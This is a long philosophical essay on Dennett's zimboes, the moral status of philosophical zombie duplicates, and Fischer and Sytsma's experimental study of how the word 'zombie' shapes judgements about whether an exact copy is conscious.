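### Zimboes

In 1991 Dennett coined the word "zimbo" for a zombie that also has informational states about its own states. A simple zombie that touches a stove registers heat and pulls away. A zimbo also believes that its hand hurts, remembers yesterday's burn as worse, and wonders why it minds so much. To avoid assuming that a zombie has real beliefs, Dennett adds a small "z" to words like "believes", much as McDermott adds asterisks.

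Any convincing duplicate of a human has to be a zimbo. Suppose an examiner asks what it was like to answer the last question, and then what it is like to think about this one. A person answers by reflecting on her own states of mind. The duplicate must answer just as well for as long as the examiner keeps asking, so it needs some process that serves the same function as reflection.

This follows directly for a physical duplicate, because its brain does whatever the original's brain does. A merely behavioural duplicate might in principle find the answers in a quite different way. Dennett (2001) rules this out in *The Zombic Hunch*, arguing that only a miracle could keep up the behaviour without that kind of inner activity. His claim is about what could work in practice and does not follow from the definition alone.

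The same reasoning extends to every belief that a person has about her own experience.

1. A woman believes that today's headache is worse than yesterday's.
2. The belief affects what she says and does. She tells her doctor, for example, and takes a second tablet.
3. Her duplicate says and does the same things.
4. So something in the duplicate does what the belief does in her.

A defender of zombies who rejected step 4 for some belief would have to accept that the twins could behave differently, which contradicts the definition of a zombie. Dennett thinks "the game is over" once she accepts it. Zimboes think they are conscious and suffer, but on the defender's view they are wrong, in a way that neither they nor we could ever discover. Dennett designed the zimbo to force a choice. If zimboes are conscious after all, some zombies are conscious and the concept contradicts itself. If they are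 not, he says, the defender's notion of consciousness isn't tied to anything familiar.

The second half of the choice is much less damaging than Dennett suggests. A defender will answer that nothing is more familiar than how a headache feels, and that this feeling is what the zimbo lacks. But the four steps do not depend on who is right. Whatever a reader believes about consciousness, she has to give her zombie a working counterpart of everything its conscious twin believes, including the twin's belief that she is not a zombie.

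### Taking health away from a healthy body

Flanagan and Polger defend conscious inessentialism, the thesis that anything intelligent we do consciously could in principle be done without consciousness. Dennett invents a parallel thesis about health. We may need to be healthy to pole-vault, swim the English Channel or climb Everest, but something that wasn't healthy at all could in principle do all of these things. Someone who accepted this might find it a great mystery what health is for.

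Dennett compares consciousness to health. If someone says she can imagine a body that lacks health even though its heart, lungs, muscles and immune system work perfectly, she is mistakenly treating health as an extra component that a body might have or lack. Dennett thinks people make the same mistake when they claim to imagine removing consciousness while leaving every cognitive system intact.

The analogy shows that a feeling of having subtracted something is weak evidence, because a person could have the same feeling about health and be wrong. It doesn't establish that consciousness is like health. We accept that a body with everything in working order is healthy because we think that's all there is to being healthy. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether being conscious consists in having certain capacities, and a defender of zombies will say that a list of working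 parts doesn't settle whether someone is conscious.

### A test, and a woman who is going to be killed

Dennett suggests that anyone who finds a difference between conscious beings and zombies should ask whether the same difference separates zimboes from simpler zombies. If it does, they have probably been comparing a human with a crude zombie. "Zombies are not upset by memories of pain" fails this test, because zimboes are upset by such memories, at least in the functional sense, while simpler zombies are not. "There is nothing it is like to be a zombie" passes, because it is true of both kinds.

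Dennett uses the test on arguments about consciousness, but it works equally well on the reasons people give for their moral judgments.

A zombie copy of a woman moves and talks as she does but has no experience. A man tells it that he will destroy it on Friday, and it registers the message.

A reader might say that destroying the copy is not seriously wrong because it wouldn't mind, but that reader may have overlooked details that the definition of a zombie requires.

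> On Monday a man tells the duplicate that he will kill her on Friday. Her heart pounds, she can't finish her dinner, and every conversation drifts back to Friday. She has a train ticket to visit her brother and can't decide whether to tell him. She begs the man to wait until her daughter's exams are over, and afterwards she is ashamed of having begged. On Wednesday she notices she is calmer, which frightens her because she takes it as a sign that she is giving up. When the man tells her, correctly, that she is a zombie and has no experience, she is furious and says she has never felt anything so strongly in her life.

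Words such as "ashamed" and "frightens" here refer to states that do what shame and fear do but involve no feeling. A reader who objects to these words can put a small "z" after each one without changing the events described.

| What the short description omits | Why the duplicate must have it | What a reader may conclude if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dread, in its functional form | Her twin's dread shows in her pulse, her appetite and her conversation | The zombie doesn't mind |
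| Plans | Her twin would agonise over the ticket and the visit | Killing the zombie frustrates nothing |
| Pleas | Her twin would beg | Nobody is asking for mercy |
| Reflections on her own fear | Her twin would notice the fear change and say so | Nothing in there is keeping track of what happens |
| The belief that she is conscious | Her twin would protest if someone called her a zombie | The zombie would agree that it is empty |

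Every item in the table distinguishes zimboes from simpler zombies, not the duplicate from her twin, so none of them can explain why the duplicate would matter less. A reader passes the test if she still thinks the duplicate matters less and her reason is that there is nothing it is like to be the duplicate.

The difference between the two descriptions matters for what a verdict is worth as evidence. Take a rival to the consciousness requirement on which a being has moral status if it has plans and wishes that others can frustrate. This theory and the requirement both imply that the being in the short description doesn't matter, so a reader who says so has given neither theory an advantage over the other. They part company over the full description, because the duplicate's dread and pleas do everything that dread and pleas do in us. (Whether what she has counts as really wishing, and whether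 people's verdicts change once an author spells out her preferences, are matters for a later check.)

Some readers will become unsure by the end of the full description. Dennett addressed a similar loss of confidence in a debate with John Searle about computers. Searle had imagined a system that converses perfectly by following rules for manipulating symbols, and found it obvious that nothing in it understood the conversation. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, repeats his reply that if people are unsure about a system once they grasp how complex it would be, their original conviction came from imagining "too simple a case". By the same reasoning, a reader who was certain about the short description but wavers over the long one should not treat her earlier certainty as a judgement about zombies.

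Her new doubt may also have a bad cause. The long description uses details that novelists use to make us feel for a character, and by the last sentence a reader can easily have put the feelings back in without noticing. She then hesitates because she is imagining a frightened woman. Neither description is neutral, so it helps to read both and ask each time what the imagined being has and lacks.

### Why the absence is hard to picture

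A zombie and its conscious twin look the same from the outside, so a mental picture of the zombie begging is equally a picture of its twin begging. No detail in the picture shows that the zombie lacks experience, and there is nothing to picture from the zombie's point of view because it doesn't have one.

Thomas Nagel distinguished two kinds of imagining in a footnote to his 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. When we imagine something perceptually, we call up a state like the one we would be in if we perceived it, as when we picture a friend's face. When we imagine something sympathetically, we call up a state that resembles the thing itself. This works only for mental states, such as a friend's toothache. Nagel noted that we imagine bodies and brains perceptually and experiences sympathetically, and that the two kinds of imagining are independent. We can therefore imagine any brain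 state with any experience, or with none, so the connection between them will look accidental even if it is necessary.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hill, and later Hill with Brian McLaughlin, gave a similar explanation. They hold that we conceive of conscious states with one mental faculty and of physical facts with another, which helps to explain why zombies seem so easy to conceive of and why the claim that they are impossible is so hard to understand. Nagel himself later called the intuition that a normally functioning human organism could be a completely unconscious zombie "an illusion", as Dennett points out. He based this on the view that we do not yet have the concepts to understand how one process could be both physical and subjective, not on functionalism.

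Nagel's distinction also suggests how a reader comes to leave things out. Her perceptual image of the duplicate would fit the twin equally well. To imagine a zombie, she can stop imagining sympathetically, but that only leaves the experience out of her picture, like the toes in Marcus's example. We normally understand other people's hopes and fears by imagining them from the inside, so she is likely to leave out the duplicate's plans as well as the feelings. Sympathy is also a large part of what makes us care about anyone, so if she has stopped sympathizing to picture the case, it is no surprise that she feels little concern for the victim.

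Or she can change the zombie's outside, giving it a blank stare or a flat voice so that its lack of experience shows. Allin Cottrell, who defends Dennett's approach, opens a paper on zombies with a passage in which Wittgenstein describes something like this. Alone in his room, Wittgenstein could imagine that the people around him were automata, going about their business with fixed looks, as if in a trance. He then invited his readers to hold on to this idea in the street, telling themselves that the children over there are mere automata. He expected the words to become meaningless or produce an uncanny feeling. Zombies behave just as people usually do, and people in a trance do not, so he had not pictured a world of zombies in his room.

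Readers can also miss the duplicate's fear by looking too closely. In 1714 Leibniz asked his readers to imagine walking into a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. He said they would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Dennett suspects that Leibniz missed the patterns that matter because they are visible only at a higher level of description. Similarly, someone watching single switches in an enlarged computer would not find its chess strategy. The description "a physically exact duplicate" already includes the duplicate's dread of Friday, since her brain does everything her twin's does, but a reader who pictures a great many particles in motion is unlikely to notice it.

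This explains how careful people could go wrong, but it doesn't show that they do. As noted in the previous section, Chalmers and Woodling deny that one must imagine consciousness, or its absence, from the inside. If they are right, a reader can understand the sentence "she has no experience" without picturing the absence, just as she can understand that a number is not prime without picturing this. She would still need the full description to keep the rest of the duplicate in mind.

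### How much the charge proves

Dennett's "invariably" goes beyond his evidence, which in the 1995 paper consists of mistakes by Moody, by Flanagan and Polger, and by his students. He says he has never seen an argument for distinguishing zombies from conscious beings that avoided such mistakes, and he believes the philosophical tradition of zombies "would die overnight" if philosophers stopped making them. But he admits that he "cannot prove it a priori" and that some philosophers may not be making these mistakes.

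Some defenders of zombies had arguably already included the behaviour that Dennett accuses people of forgetting, or did so at once. According to Chalmers's annotated list, *zombies on the web*, Selmer Bringsjord also commented on Moody, arguing in *In defense of impenetrable zombies* that nobody could really tell zombies and humans apart. The list also includes a 1993 commentary in which Chalmers presents "Zombie Dave" as a case study in ascribing experiences to oneself without having any. Both men included this behaviour without giving up on zombies.

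By 2001 Dennett had conceded something close to this. He discusses a 1967 *New Yorker* cover by Saul Steinberg on which a chain of associations fills a man's thought balloon. Dennett says that the drawing would depict a zombie's head just as well, that Chalmers agrees, and that anyone who thinks they are both wrong has a mistaken concept of a zombie. He calls Chalmers particularly acute about the standard ways of mis-imagining zombies. But he objects when Chalmers asks for fundamental laws from which we could deduce that zombies are impossible. Dennett thinks that nobody demands such laws to show why there could be no pseudo-kangaroos, and that only someone who already believes in a deep divide between conscious and unconscious things would demand them for zombies.

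So at least one person has met Dennett's standard and still holds the relevant moral views. Chalmers would save one human over five zombies, and we cannot dismiss his verdict by pointing out that students forget about painful memories. To show that a careful reader's verdict rests on the error, a critic would have to find something that this reader left out and show that the verdict changes when she puts it back. Dennett's charge has more force against the verdicts of people who have not thought much about zombies. If a poll gives them a line or two, its results can't show whether they had a zimbo in mind or a sleepwalker. (Other researchers have since tested experimentally Dennett's suggestion that people picture zombies wrongly, and their work belongs to the check on the word itself.)

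The "Zombic Hunch" is Dennett's name for the intuition that even a flawless zombie would differ in some real way from someone who is conscious. He says he feels this intuition as strongly as anybody but refuses to believe it. In *Science as Intuition Pump*, Williams and Barwich (2025) complain that critics sometimes take him to dismiss first-person intuition altogether. His distinction between feeling a hunch and believing it supports their complaint.

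His admission also counts against what he said in 1995. Dennett knows as well as anyone how much goes on in a zombie's head, and he still feels the hunch. So the hunch doesn't come only from forgetting things, and correcting people's pictures of zombies seems unlikely to make it vanish overnight. In the later paper he no longer expects it to vanish. He compares it to the appearance that the Sun goes round the Earth, which has survived although we have learned to disregard it, and he predicts that people will one day chuckle over our bafflement about consciousness. Nicholas Humphrey, who heard Dennett make this prediction in a lecture, writes in *In Reply* that he thought it "not quite right" and did not expect future philosophers to chuckle.

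The comparison with the Earth sets a high standard. Astronomers had independent evidence that the Earth moves, and they could explain why it would seem still to people moving with it. Since it would seem still whether or not it moved, the appearance is no evidence that it is still. To meet that standard, Dennett would need to show that we would have the hunch even if there were no difference between zombies and conscious people.

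The zimbo gives him part of what he needs. By definition, a zombie twin of any philosopher who reports the hunch also reports it and defends it in the same words. She makes the same moral choices too. In the trolley case, she sends the trolley towards the five zombies and explains that, unlike the human on the other track, they feel nothing. Whatever physical process leads her to this verdict also occurs in her conscious twin, and in the zombie it runs to completion without any experience to respond to.

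A defender can accept all this and deny that it debunks the verdict. Her opponent has shown that a being without experience could reach the verdict, but the question is whether people would reach it if experience didn't matter. She may add, with Chalmers, that experience can justify people's beliefs about their own minds without causing them, so that she knows something her zombie twin only appears to know. But even if experience justifies her belief that she has experiences, she would need a separate argument that it also justifies her belief that experience is what gives a person moral status.

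## Check what the word "zombie" adds

Dennett accused philosophers of picturing zombies wrongly, but he did not explain why people who know the definition would keep making this mistake. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma argue that the word is partly responsible, because "zombie" still brings to mind horror-film monsters after an author has explained that she means something else. To test this, they gave two groups of people the same story with one noun changed.

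The argument against physicalism and the trolley cases both use the word "zombie", but its film associations could mislead readers more in the trolley cases. Frankish points out in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness* that the word makes most people think of a creature that feels nothing and is fine to shoot. A reader who applies this image to a philosophical zombie has assumed an answer to the moral question before considering the case.

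### How a familiar meaning outlasts a definition

People fill in descriptions as they read. Someone who reads "tomato" thinks of red within a quarter of a second and can drop the thought about a second later if the text makes clear that the tomato is green. Writers rely on this, so they usually mention only what is out of the ordinary.

The habit causes trouble with some words that have several related senses. In *Lingering stereotypes* (2019), Fischer and Engelhardt studied the verb "see". In a sample of 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, it meant seeing with the eyes 68% of the time and understanding, as in "I see your point", about 12%. They asked 23 psychology students whether sentences like "Josh sees the issues in play" imply that the issues are in front of Josh. The students were confident that they do not, giving an average rating of 1.58 on a scale from 1 (the conclusion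 would typically fail) to 5 (it would typically hold). But in the main experiment, which combined plausibility ratings with measurements of pupil size, competent speakers still drew such inferences.

The proposed explanation is that features which usually occur together keep one another active in the mind. Seeing something normally involves looking at it, being near it and knowing what it is. To understand the sentence about Josh, a reader needs only the idea of knowing, but she can't fully suppress the other two. Fischer and Sytsma expect this effect, called linguistic salience bias, when a word meets three conditions.

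1. One of its senses is much more familiar than the others.
2. To understand a less familiar sense, people have to set aside some features of the familiar one.
3. They have to keep other features of the familiar one.

*Supplementary Materials for Zombie Intuitions* describes several preliminary studies of whether "zombie" meets these conditions. Two coders sorted 500 random sentences containing the word from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. Among the sentences they could classify, "zombie" had its film sense in 81%, meant a listless person in about 15%, a rum cocktail in 2.5%, and the philosopher's zombie in 0.3%.

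Seventy-nine people rated how typical various traits are of zombies on a scale from 1 to 7. Rotting bodies scored 6.14, attacking humans 6.06 and lifeless faces 5.39. A philosophical zombie has none of these traits, so they can be set aside. The feature to keep is the lack of experience, which another group of 91 people rated about as typical of zombies as moving stiffly.

People also seem to read more into the word "zombie" than the typical traits of zombies. When 213 people judged how plausible it was that various beings were conscious, they rated "zombies" lower than beings that "have rotting bodies and attack and eat humans". The researchers worded the question in four ways. Zombies scored clearly below robots on two of the wordings and clearly below geraniums on two.

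Fischer and Engelhardt predicted the bias only for words that people use very often, such as "see", because frequent use ties the features together. "Zombie" is a rare word, and the later version of the hypothesis drops the frequency requirement. The supplement suggests that the word's rarity may be one reason why most of the effects were small. The results for "see" therefore support the claim about "zombie" only indirectly, and that claim needs its own experiment.

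### One story, two nouns

Fischer and Sytsma first asked 58 people whether zombies are conceivable. They described an exact duplicate that lacks conscious experience, and asked whether the story was contradictory and whether it was conceivable that such duplicates might exist one day. If participants understood both questions, those who found the story more contradictory should have been less inclined to call the duplicates conceivable. But the two answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.04). About a quarter of the participants were neutral on both questions, 17% said that the story was contradictory and the duplicates conceivable, and 9% denied both. The wording of the conceivability question may have added to the confusion, since "might exist one day" invites a guess about future technology. The researchers concluded that they could not learn much by asking lay people directly.

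They used Chalmers's idea of positive conceivability. Anyone who imagined the copy and judged it both indistinguishable from a human and without conscious experience would count as having conceived of a zombie, at least at first sight.

In the main experiment, participants read a story in which future scientists scan a person's body and brain and build an exact physical copy, molecule by molecule. Half of the participants read about a "zombie" and the other half about a "duplicate". Both groups read that the copy would have a body and brain just like the original person's and would behave just like that person, but that "all is dark inside". Participants then had to imagine that scientists copied an average person in this way and say what the copy would be like.

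The researchers borrowed the phrase "all is dark inside" from Chalmers's 1996 book so that participants would have to work out that the copy lacked experience. If the story had said so plainly, they could have matched the question to a sentence they had just read without thinking about the rest of the story.

Participants then rated ten statements about the copy from 1 ("totally disagree") to 7 ("totally agree"). Four attributed consciousness to it, three attributed traits typical of film zombies, such as having a rotting body and attacking and eating humans, and three attributed traits that film zombies lack, such as thinking and being intelligent.

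The researchers recruited people through Google advertisements for a free personality test. The 638 who qualified were native English speakers raised in North America, aged 16 or over, with little or no training in philosophy. The researchers then removed everyone who overlooked an instruction to pick a particular number, or who wrongly said that the copy's brain or behaviour differed from the original's. That left 247 people, of whom 122 had read the word "zombie" and 125 the word "duplicate".

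Excluding more than 60% of a sample can distort a result, so the researchers also measured the effect of the word "zombie" among the people they had excluded. Across all ten statements, the word shifted average ratings by 0.54 points among those who failed the attention check, 0.58 among those who failed only the questions about the story, and 0.66 among those who passed everything. Neither the exclusions nor careless reading therefore explains the effect.

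Three of the statements about consciousness worked well. People who had read "duplicate" gave them an average rating of 5.02, and people who had read "zombie" gave them 4.20, which is not reliably different from the neutral 4. So the word "zombie" moved the average response from mild agreement that the copy was conscious to no clear view, but not to the view that it lacked experience.

The effects on the film traits were smaller. People who had read "zombie" were somewhat more inclined to agree that the copy would have a rotting body and eat humans, and less inclined to agree that it would think and be intelligent. The word had no detectable effect on whether they thought it would move slowly and have a lifeless face.

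### Where "up to half" comes from

Average ratings do not show how many people managed to conceive of a zombie. To count them, Fischer and Sytsma kept only the 188 participants who positively agreed that the copy had a brain like the original's and denied that it behaved differently. They counted how many of these also disagreed with each statement about consciousness. The first two columns of figures give these percentages, and the third gives the fall from "zombie" to "duplicate" as a share of the "zombie" figure.

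| Statement about the copy | Denied by "zombie" readers (93 people) | Denied by "duplicate" readers (95 people) | Share of denials that disappears | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would be capable of conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% | 38% | 0.04 |
| It would have an inner mental life, including feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% | 50% | 0.003 |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% | 49% | 0.01 |
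| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% | 29% | 0.107 |

Of the people who read the story with "zombie" in it, 39.8% denied that the copy had an inner mental life, compared with 20.0% of those who read "duplicate". The difference of 19.8 percentage points suggests that about half of the people who denied the copy an inner life after reading "zombie" would not have done so if they had read "duplicate". Fischer and Sytsma conclude that salience bias accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies when a thought experiment uses the word "zombie".

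Half is the largest of four estimates. For that estimate, 37 people in one group denied the copy an inner life, compared with 19 in the other. The p-values are also one-tailed, so they count only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double them, raising the p-value for "capable of conscious experiences" to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Ratings of the statement that there is something it would feel like to be the copy did not differ reliably by either standard. This statement is the closest of the four to philosophers' definition of consciousness, but many participants seem not to have understood it. In a preliminary study, more than half of participants chose the neutral 4 for a similar statement.

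The estimate also assumes that "duplicate" is neutral, which Frankish doubts. If a neutral wording had led 30% of people to say the copy has no inner life (an invented figure), "zombie" would account for only 9.8 of the 39.8 points, about a quarter. The rest of the gap would come from "duplicate" making people less likely to deny the copy an inner life.

### The argument from majority dissent

Even when the story used the word "duplicate", 15% to 20% of participants denied that the copy was conscious on the three statements that people understood. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that most lay people do not find zombies conceivable even at first sight. This is a bigger claim than the one about the word, because it would count against zombie cases however they are worded.

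They draw support from a 2014 study in which Peressini asked undergraduates whether a medical procedure could remove your inner experience without affecting your brain or outward behaviour, and whether there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to you with no inner experience at all. Only 8% found the first possible, and only 12% the second. The questions described the lack of inner experience literally, so the metaphor of darkness can't explain the low figures.

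Fischer and Sytsma acknowledge that a minority can still be right, so they looked for signs that this one was better placed to judge. Participants with more education, or more training in psychology or the natural sciences, were no more likely to deny that the copy was conscious. More religious participants were slightly more likely to deny it (the correlation between religiosity and attributing consciousness was −0.23). The researchers had predicted this because religious people are more likely to believe in a soul that scientists could not copy.

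They treat the two sides as peers, people equally well placed to answer, because the minority showed no sign of special insight. On one view of disagreement, everyone should then give each peer's opinion equal weight. On another, one should also weigh the original evidence, but here that is little more than a short story, so the majority's opinions outweigh it. On either view, they argue, the minority's judgement is no longer good evidence that zombies are conceivable.

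Philosophers answered differently in a survey that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014. About 60% said that zombies are conceivable and 16% said that they are not. The rest were undecided, did not know the literature or found the question unclear. Fischer and Sytsma discount these answers because the survey used the word "zombie". They cite an unpublished study in which philosophers showed salience bias with other words, which suggests that philosophers may not resist the film meaning even though they meet the technical one more often.

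That is weak evidence for dismissing a 60% majority. Survey respondents judged whether zombies are conceivable, while participants in the main experiment imagined a copy and said what it would be like, so the 60% and the 15–20% are answers to different questions. The survey also had no second version with a different noun, so we cannot tell how many philosophers would have changed their answer.

### Did the experiment ask the right question?

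The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"* includes commentaries by Chalmers, Frankish, Michelle Liu and Edouard Machery, and a reply by Fischer and Sytsma.

In *All is Dark Inside*, Liu accepts that the word "zombie" makes a difference but says that this alone does not threaten the argument against physicalism, which can do without the word. Liu objects to the claim that most lay people cannot conceive of zombies. A metaphor works only if readers can tell what it is about, and the story participants read does not mention experience before the phrase "all is dark inside". Chalmers first says that a zombie has no conscious experience and then adds the metaphor. "Dark" can also mean sinister, gloomy or mysterious. A participant who ignored or misread the phrase would know only that the copy was exactly like a person, and would naturally think it conscious.

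One of the preliminary studies supports her. When people rated beings that "are alive but where everything is dark inside", they tended to find it plausible that such beings were conscious. The researchers suggest that some people took the phrase to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings".

Their paper gives two answers to this worry. One is that nothing in the story about copying an average person suggests gloom. The other is that a clearer statement might not help. People infer that a being is conscious because it is exactly like us, so if an author insists that it is not conscious, readers may infer that it is not exactly like us after all. Peressini's low figures seemed to confirm this.

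Liu replies that Peressini's students probably thought about what the laws of nature allow, and a zombie could be coherent even if the laws of nature rule it out. She also proposes a different sentence, saying that something is strange about the copy's mind and "it is like the lights are on but nobody is home". She admits that the phrase usually describes stupidity or absent-mindedness, but she expects readers to discard this meaning because the copy behaves normally. But salience bias is supposed to prevent readers from discarding a phrase's usual meaning, so her sentence might replace one unwanted association with another.

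In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers (2021) calls the result unsurprising. He points out that "zombie" means a being without consciousness by stipulation, and that even in ordinary use it strongly suggests the lack of a normal mental life. By his count, the "zombie" story signals the absence of consciousness about five times and the "duplicate" story once. Leaving aside the phrase about darkness, one group in effect had to say whether a non-conscious duplicate would be conscious, and the other whether a duplicate would be. He would answer no to the first question "by definition" and yes to the second, because a duplicate of him in any world much like ours would be conscious.

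This objection is strong against the argument from majority dissent. A philosopher in the "duplicate" group who missed the metaphor or found it obscure could have rated the copy as fully conscious while believing that zombies are conceivable, and the experiment would have counted her as a dissenter. The ratings are evidence against conceivability only if they come from people who understood that the copy was supposed to lack experience and still could not imagine it that way. The checks covered only the copy's brain and behaviour, so they don't show that participants understood this.

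The objection is weaker against the claim about the word. The story introduced "zombie" in quotation marks as another name for an exact physical duplicate, and it never defined the term as non-conscious. Participants who read more into the word were drawing on its usual meaning. Chalmers could say that this helped them understand the author correctly, and he may be right about the lack of experience. But they were also more inclined to expect a rotting body and an appetite for humans, which can't be a correct understanding of a story in which the copy's body is just like the original person's. Chalmers doubts that the experiment does much to show an influence of "rotting flesh and the like", and the effect was small. But it is the study's best evidence that film monsters affected people's judgement, because the stipulation cannot account for it.

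He adds that philosophers made the same argument for years with other labels, such as Campbell's "imitation man" and Block's "absent qualia", and that it seemed about as effective. This is only his impression of how other philosophers reacted, but it suggests that the intuition doesn't depend on the word.

Frankish, a physicalist, would be glad to see "zombie" disappear from the debate, but he warns that "duplicate" may mislead people too. Conceiving of a zombie means imagining a bare duplicate, which has our physical properties and nothing else. People may instead imagine a rich duplicate, which also has whatever normally comes with those properties under the actual laws of nature. Someone who believes that the brain produces consciousness as fire produces smoke would expect a copied brain to produce it too, so she would call the copy conscious even though she thinks consciousness is something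 beyond the brain's physical properties. Frankish suggests that "duplicate" may encourage this reading and so hide a dualist intuition, just as "zombie" may hide a physicalist one.

Machery's contribution to the symposium is *How to Kill the Undeads?* The background section covered his general doubts about intuitions, and the argument from majority dissent owes a good deal to his work. Fischer and Sytsma draw a narrower lesson than he does from the effect of wording. If we knew only that two wordings produce different answers, we would have a reason to distrust both. But Fischer and Sytsma think salience bias explains the difference, so we can discard the answers to the "zombie" wording and keep the others. *The challenge and art of examining conceivability intuitions* is their reply to the commentaries. The Brains Blog describes a difficulty common to the whole symposium, which is that readers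 often fail to combine information from different parts of a story.

That selective approach works only if the remaining wording is sound, and Liu and Frankish have both given reasons to doubt that it is. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the word "zombie" changes how people imagine an exact duplicate, but much weaker evidence of how many people can imagine a duplicate that lacks experience.

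### What the noun could do to a moral verdict

Fischer and Sytsma asked what the copy would be like, not how anyone should treat it, so their "up to half" figure cannot be applied to a trolley poll. If 70% of people would let the trolley kill five zombies, it does not follow that 35% would let it kill five duplicates, because a person can change her mind about whether a being is conscious without changing her mind about whom to save, and vice versa.

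The word's effect on beliefs about consciousness may even be harmless in a moral case. An author who asks whether zombies matter has stipulated that they feel nothing, so a noun that helps readers accept this is useful. Someone who read about unfeeling "duplicates" and still believed that they felt something would be judging a different case. A later check covers this opposite distortion.

Any distortion would come from the other associations of the word "zombie". Participants thought the "zombie" was less likely to think and be intelligent, although it behaved exactly like the person it copied. Some may have meant that it would lack conscious thoughts, which would be consistent with the story. But anyone who imagined a dim-witted copy was imagining a being with fewer plans and less to lose, like the reader in the previous section who forgot about the train ticket and the daughter's exams.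 Unlike philosophical zombies, film zombies are also already dead, and they threaten people, so killing them is self-defence.

If associations like these affect moral verdicts, people will be more willing to sacrifice zombies whether or not the consciousness requirement is true. Their verdicts will then be weaker evidence for the requirement, as in the calculation in the background section. The data on the copy's consciousness do not show whether this effect exists or how large it is.

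### Varying the word in a moral question

An experiment could measure the effect of the word "zombie" directly by combining two wordings with two lengths of description. Each participant would read one of four versions of a case in which a trolley will kill either one ordinary human or five beings without experience.

One version would call the being a "zombie" and the other a "duplicate". Both would describe it literally as an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience of any kind. This answers Liu's complaint about the metaphor and much of Chalmers's about unequal information. It would also deal with Frankish's worry, because readers could no longer take the copy to have whatever experience normally accompanies a brain. Fischer and Sytsma avoided literal statements because they wanted to discover whether people would judge the copy to be conscious. A moral experiment can state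 the absence of experience because it is part of the case.

The thin description would stop there. The full one would add a passage like the account of the woman who is told on Monday that she will die on Friday, including her dread, plans and pleas. After choosing, participants would say whether they thought the five beings felt anything, could think and plan, or were dangerous.

The table gives five patterns the results might show. The figures are invented, and each is the percentage of people who send the trolley towards the five beings.

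| Thin, "zombie" | Thin, "duplicate" | Full, "zombie" | Full, "duplicate" | What the pattern would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Neither the noun nor missing detail produces the verdict |
| 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | The noun fills gaps in a short description, and detail corrects it |
| 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 | The noun's effect survives a full description, as salience bias predicts |
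| 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | The short description matters and the noun does not |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 | The noun matters only once readers have details that arouse sympathy |

If all four figures were the same, critics could not attribute the verdict to readers picturing film monsters or forgetting the zombie's plans, and polls that use the word "zombie" would be about as informative as any others. If the word mattered only in the thin versions, longer cases would fix the problem. But if it mattered equally in the thin and longer versions, no amount of explanation would be enough, and philosophers would have to drop the word and disregard verdicts given in response to it.

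The researchers would need the follow-up questions to interpret the other two patterns. Suppose a full description lowers the figure from 70 to 50 whichever noun people read. They might have realised that the beings have plans and fears in the functional sense and decided that these count for something, or they might have stopped believing that the beings feel nothing. The change would be evidence against the consciousness requirement only in the first case, so the researchers should compare the verdicts of those who still said that the beings felt nothing.

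The last pattern is the most awkward for anyone who wants to abolish the word "zombie". The word may stop people from taking the beings' pleas seriously, or it may remind them of the stipulation that the beings feel nothing, which a moving story would otherwise make them forget. If readers of "duplicate" more often said that the beings felt something, the reminder would be the better explanation, and those readers' verdicts would be less reliable.

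Such an experiment would have to be larger than the original. It would need roughly 190 people in each of the four groups to detect that the noun shifts verdicts by 20 percentage points in the thin versions and not at all in the full ones. This assumes the usual statistical standards of an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% significance threshold. About 750 people would therefore have to pass the checks, and if the same share failed as in Fischer and Sytsma's study, the researchers would have to recruit more than 1,900.

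## Ask again with the duplicate's preferences and agency spelled out

The woman who learned on Monday that a man would kill her on Friday begged him to wait and worried about her train ticket. The story leaves open whether she really wanted to see her brother or was only in a state that functions like wanting. If she has real preferences, killing her frustrates them, and some philosophers think that this wrongs her even if she feels nothing. Readers therefore have to decide whether this duplicate has real preferences before they can say what she loses by being killed.

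### Does the duplicate want anything?

On a functionalist account, a person wants something if they are in a state that, together with their beliefs, moves them to pursue it. The woman wants to see her brother if some inner state leads her to buy the ticket, look up the trains and keep the weekend free. Her duplicate is in a state that does the same, so it wants to see him too. A philosopher can accept this account of desire and still think that pain is more than a causal role, so Chalmers, who rejects functional definitions of experience, can allow that zombies have desires.

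Other philosophers tie desire to feeling. In the theories of Galen Strawson and Smithies, which Chalmers cites, a person can desire something only if she can feel pleasure or satisfaction when she gets it, or perhaps when she looks forward to it. The duplicate can feel neither, so on this view it has no desires, even if it holds on to the ticket as though it did.

Smithies supports the link with Radioman, a character invented by Warren Quinn who has a brute disposition to turn on radios. He doesn't do this to hear news or music, and he gets no pleasure from it. Smithies says that Radioman doesn't really want the radios on and has no good reason to touch them. A disposition to act is therefore not enough for desire, and Smithies thinks the missing element is feeling.

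But Radioman lacks something besides feeling, because he sees nothing good about a radio being on. The duplicate can say why the visit matters, such as that her brother has been ill and she has put off seeing him for too long. Chalmers gives this reply on behalf of his Vulcans, who pursue science because they judge it important. He adds that people do many mundane things without pleasure, and that, according to neuroscientists, the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking, each of which can operate without the other. This evidence comes from creatures that can feel, so it better supports the claim that a particular want can occur without feeling than the claim that a being incapable of feeling could want things.

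Smithies has also defended the broader view that zombies cannot think at all. He holds that a state counts as a belief or a desire only if it can play a role in rational thought, and that only conscious states, or states defined by their relation to consciousness, can play that role. His reason is that rationality is tied to critical reflection, which requires introspection. On this view, the duplicate cannot have preferences.

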